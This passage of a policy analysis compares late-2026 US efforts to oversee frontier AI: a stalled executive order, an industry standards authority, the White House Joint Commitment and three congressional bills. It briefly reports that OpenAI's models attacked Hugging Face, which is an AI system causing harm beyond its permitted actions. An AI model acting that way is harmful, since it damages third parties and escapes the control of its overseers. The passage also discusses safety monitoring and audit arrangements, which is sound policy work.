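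The release of Kimi K3 set off a fall in AI-related shares, which made officials hurry to give the industry clearer rules. But Sacks used the model to argue against approvals. The Bloomberg story did not specify what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do about OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had yet gone public.

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that officials had circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a later report that the order stalled because it did not win enough support inside the administration. That account does not identify who objected. Sacks's dislike of approvals and the rivalry over which officials should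 lead on AI are plausible causes, but neither is established.

Trump's remarks in September made the order look even less likely. He posted that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and dismissed warnings about its risks as "hoaxes". At the end of the month he told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine them. His own Commerce Department was already testing models by then, though his objection, if right, would count against any testing body. Treasury still wanted a FINRA-style body in mid-September, as Gadinis noted, but it now wanted the body to report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC.

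### The companies' own authority

Companies can make an agreement without anyone's permission and use it to create a working organisation with staff, money and tests. But the agreement binds only the companies that sign it and, like any pact among rivals, carries antitrust risk.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and it credited Hassabis with the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later the planned body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted a federal overseer and dropped that plan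 only after the executive order stalled.

The companies based their plan on FINRA, but without a federal overseer it is closer to a private trade association.

The authority's planned work is also narrower than the Standards Body's. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Because it would not run tests itself, as Hassabis's body would, the authority would need far less computing power and fewer scarce specialists, so it could start sooner. It is close to the accounting model that Gadinis prefers, as it was when the accountants' committee was still a club.

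Its working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive, but the September reports name no choice. They also describe no enforcement powers, board or budget. The lack of enforcement powers matters most. If a founder released a model that had failed testing, the other two could expel it, but expulsion would do little beyond damaging its reputation. The two could also ask cloud companies not to host the model, but a joint refusal to deal with a competitor could lead to an antitrust suit.

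Coverage is another weakness. With a cut-off of 155 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, eight companies would have had a Frontier-class model in the September data. Three of them founded the authority. The other five, including Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, are outside it unless they choose to join.

One of several critics, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they would protect. Gomez competes with the three founders and so has an interest in the answer, but he is right that smaller developers would have to follow rules written by larger ones. Hassabis's design would partly remedy this by giving independent members a majority and open-source developers some seats. The authority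 could adopt both measures without waiting for a law.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran Meta's global affairs, also criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. Clegg has seen its limits at Meta, which set up and paid for an Oversight Board to review its content decisions. The board could overrule Meta on individual posts but not on product design.

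The companies' best defence of starting without a federal overseer is that they asked for one first and the administration did not provide it, so the alternative in the autumn of 2026 was no body at all. That defence is fair, but it would be more convincing if the founders added a charter clause requiring the authority to accept a federal overseer as soon as Congress or the president names one. Without such a clause, a laboratory that liked the private arrangement could later argue that a public one was unnecessary.

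### The Joint Commitment

Trump chose company pledges instead of a new institution. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with him at the White House in late September. Some accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft is not listed as a signatory, although Nadella praised Hassabis's plan.

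Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the contents. Each company promises:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems;
- an assessment by an outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members that reviews reports on progress.

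The document has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented it as a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do.

The accord at first had no deadlines either. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December each company must form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety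 Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's description of the whole accord as "nonbinding".

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because no date applies to the audit itself. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so the six auditors may be applying six different sets of standards. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had met its own standards even if those standards were weak.

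If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI launches early in 2027, it will begin certifying auditors after its three founders have hired theirs. It would then have to either approve firms that its members had chosen and were paying, or embarrass those members by rejecting the firms. Credit rating agencies faced similar commercial pressure before 2008.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for the accord to include rules for auditors because careless firms will otherwise undercut careful ones. Auditors would gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, but the worry is sound, since a laboratory choosing between two bids has little reason to pay more for a more thorough auditor. At a minimum, the task force could publish who the auditors are, what access they have and whether a laboratory has ever dismissed one.

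The pledge to set up an internal team addresses a real problem. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security for months before its models attacked Hugging Face. A team with authority might have been harder to ignore, but it would still report to the same executives. The independent board committee is therefore the more valuable promise, but it is also the one for which the companies agreed only to "aim" at a date.

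The accord may have more legal force than its wording suggests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often used that power against companies that broke public promises about privacy. A laboratory that announced an audit and never allowed one could face a similar case. Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows what the accord lacks by comparison.

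Outsiders are divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Companies may face some liability without new legislation, since OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack.

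The accord is only a small step towards the Standards Body, because it commits companies to outside checks of their procedures and not to the tests of their models that Hassabis wants. It does, however, include Meta, Nvidia and xAI as well as the three companies behind the private authority. If all six accepted an outside auditor, it would be harder for any of them to refuse an outside tester later.

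### Three bills in Congress

Only Congress can make the review compulsory, set a levy and protect the participants from antitrust claims. It has moved quickly by its own standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, nine days after Hassabis's essay, with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill came seven weeks after the long discussion draft that led to it, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

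The July text covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It put heavier duties on developers that spent more on AI. A compute threshold can miss an efficiently trained model that Hassabis's benchmark rule would catch.

Unlike Hassabis's essay, the bill defined the harm it was meant to prevent. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. Officials and Anthropic could have argued about the Fable 5 jailbreak in those terms. If weaker models could already write the same exploit, as Anthropic found, the government would have struggled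 to show that Fable 5 added a risk on that scale.

The July bill would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. In return, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) explained in an article supporting the bill. This override became the main point of dispute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft by Senate negotiators that combined the same kind of override with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models.

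On 16 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed its talks with Google and Anthropic, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to leave the states free to go further. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also asked that the government, "not AI companies", set the safety standards and that independent audits be mandatory. These demands would rule out a private authority as the final judge of safety. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

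Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was "elusive" and that events had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

By December there were three serious proposals, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

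The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards. It has also lost Obernolte's formal support, perhaps partly because it dropped the override of state laws, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hassabis also proposes a compulsory stage, but only after a voluntary one. The Act skips the voluntary stage, so it risks enforcing tests that nobody has yet shown to work. Schiff had set out part of his thinking in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, where he praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said the law should require every company to have them.

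The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use, which would cover models that never go on sale, a gap in Hassabis's proposal. Models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would give them a reason to look for dangers that the official tests missed.

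The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers are much more definite than Hassabis's sentence about a slowdown. A legal limit would also avoid most of the antitrust problem.

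None of the three bills follows Hassabis on legal form. They give a government regulator the power to block a release, which makes them closer to Dario Amodei's aviation-style agency than to FINRA. Jacobs stated the objection to FINRA's approach in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception". The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would have to find evaluators who can match the laboratories' own staff and will work for government pay. Hassabis proposed a private body to avoid this difficulty.

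The other two bills are more compatible with Hassabis's proposal because they rely on independent verification organisations for testing, and a private, industry-funded body could apply to be one of these organisations. The Commerce Department would decide, using evidence from the private body. This arrangement should also withstand the constitutional objections to private power. But the regulator would need to assign the verifiers itself, so that developers could not choose the most lenient one.

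All three bills will lapse if they have not passed by the end of the present Congress on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help, but Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as September, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

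The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, six months after the date by which Hassabis thinks open models could have the most dangerous capabilities. A voluntary body could operate in the meantime, which is now probably the best practical argument for building one.

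### How each attempt compares with Hassabis's design

The table uses the latest version of each plan as of early December 2026. "Unknown" marks points that public accounts of the plan do not settle.

| Attempt | Federal oversight | Independent board | Funding | Review before release | Compulsory step | Slowdown power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Yes | Yes, with an independent majority | Mostly industry | Yes, voluntary at first | Possible later | Possible |
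| Treasury plan and draft order | Yes, by the SEC or a Treasury official | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but the tests are unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: it would set standards for testing | No legal force; private penalties unknown | Unknown |
| Joint Commitment | Partly: a task force agrees deadlines | No shared board; each company uses its own committee | Each company hires its own auditor | Unknown | No | No |
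| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Outside verifiers; timing unknown | Partly: the government could block dangerous models | Unknown |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, using outside verifiers | Yes | Unknown |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, by government evaluators, and before internal use too | Yes | Yes, through limits on growth in capabilities |
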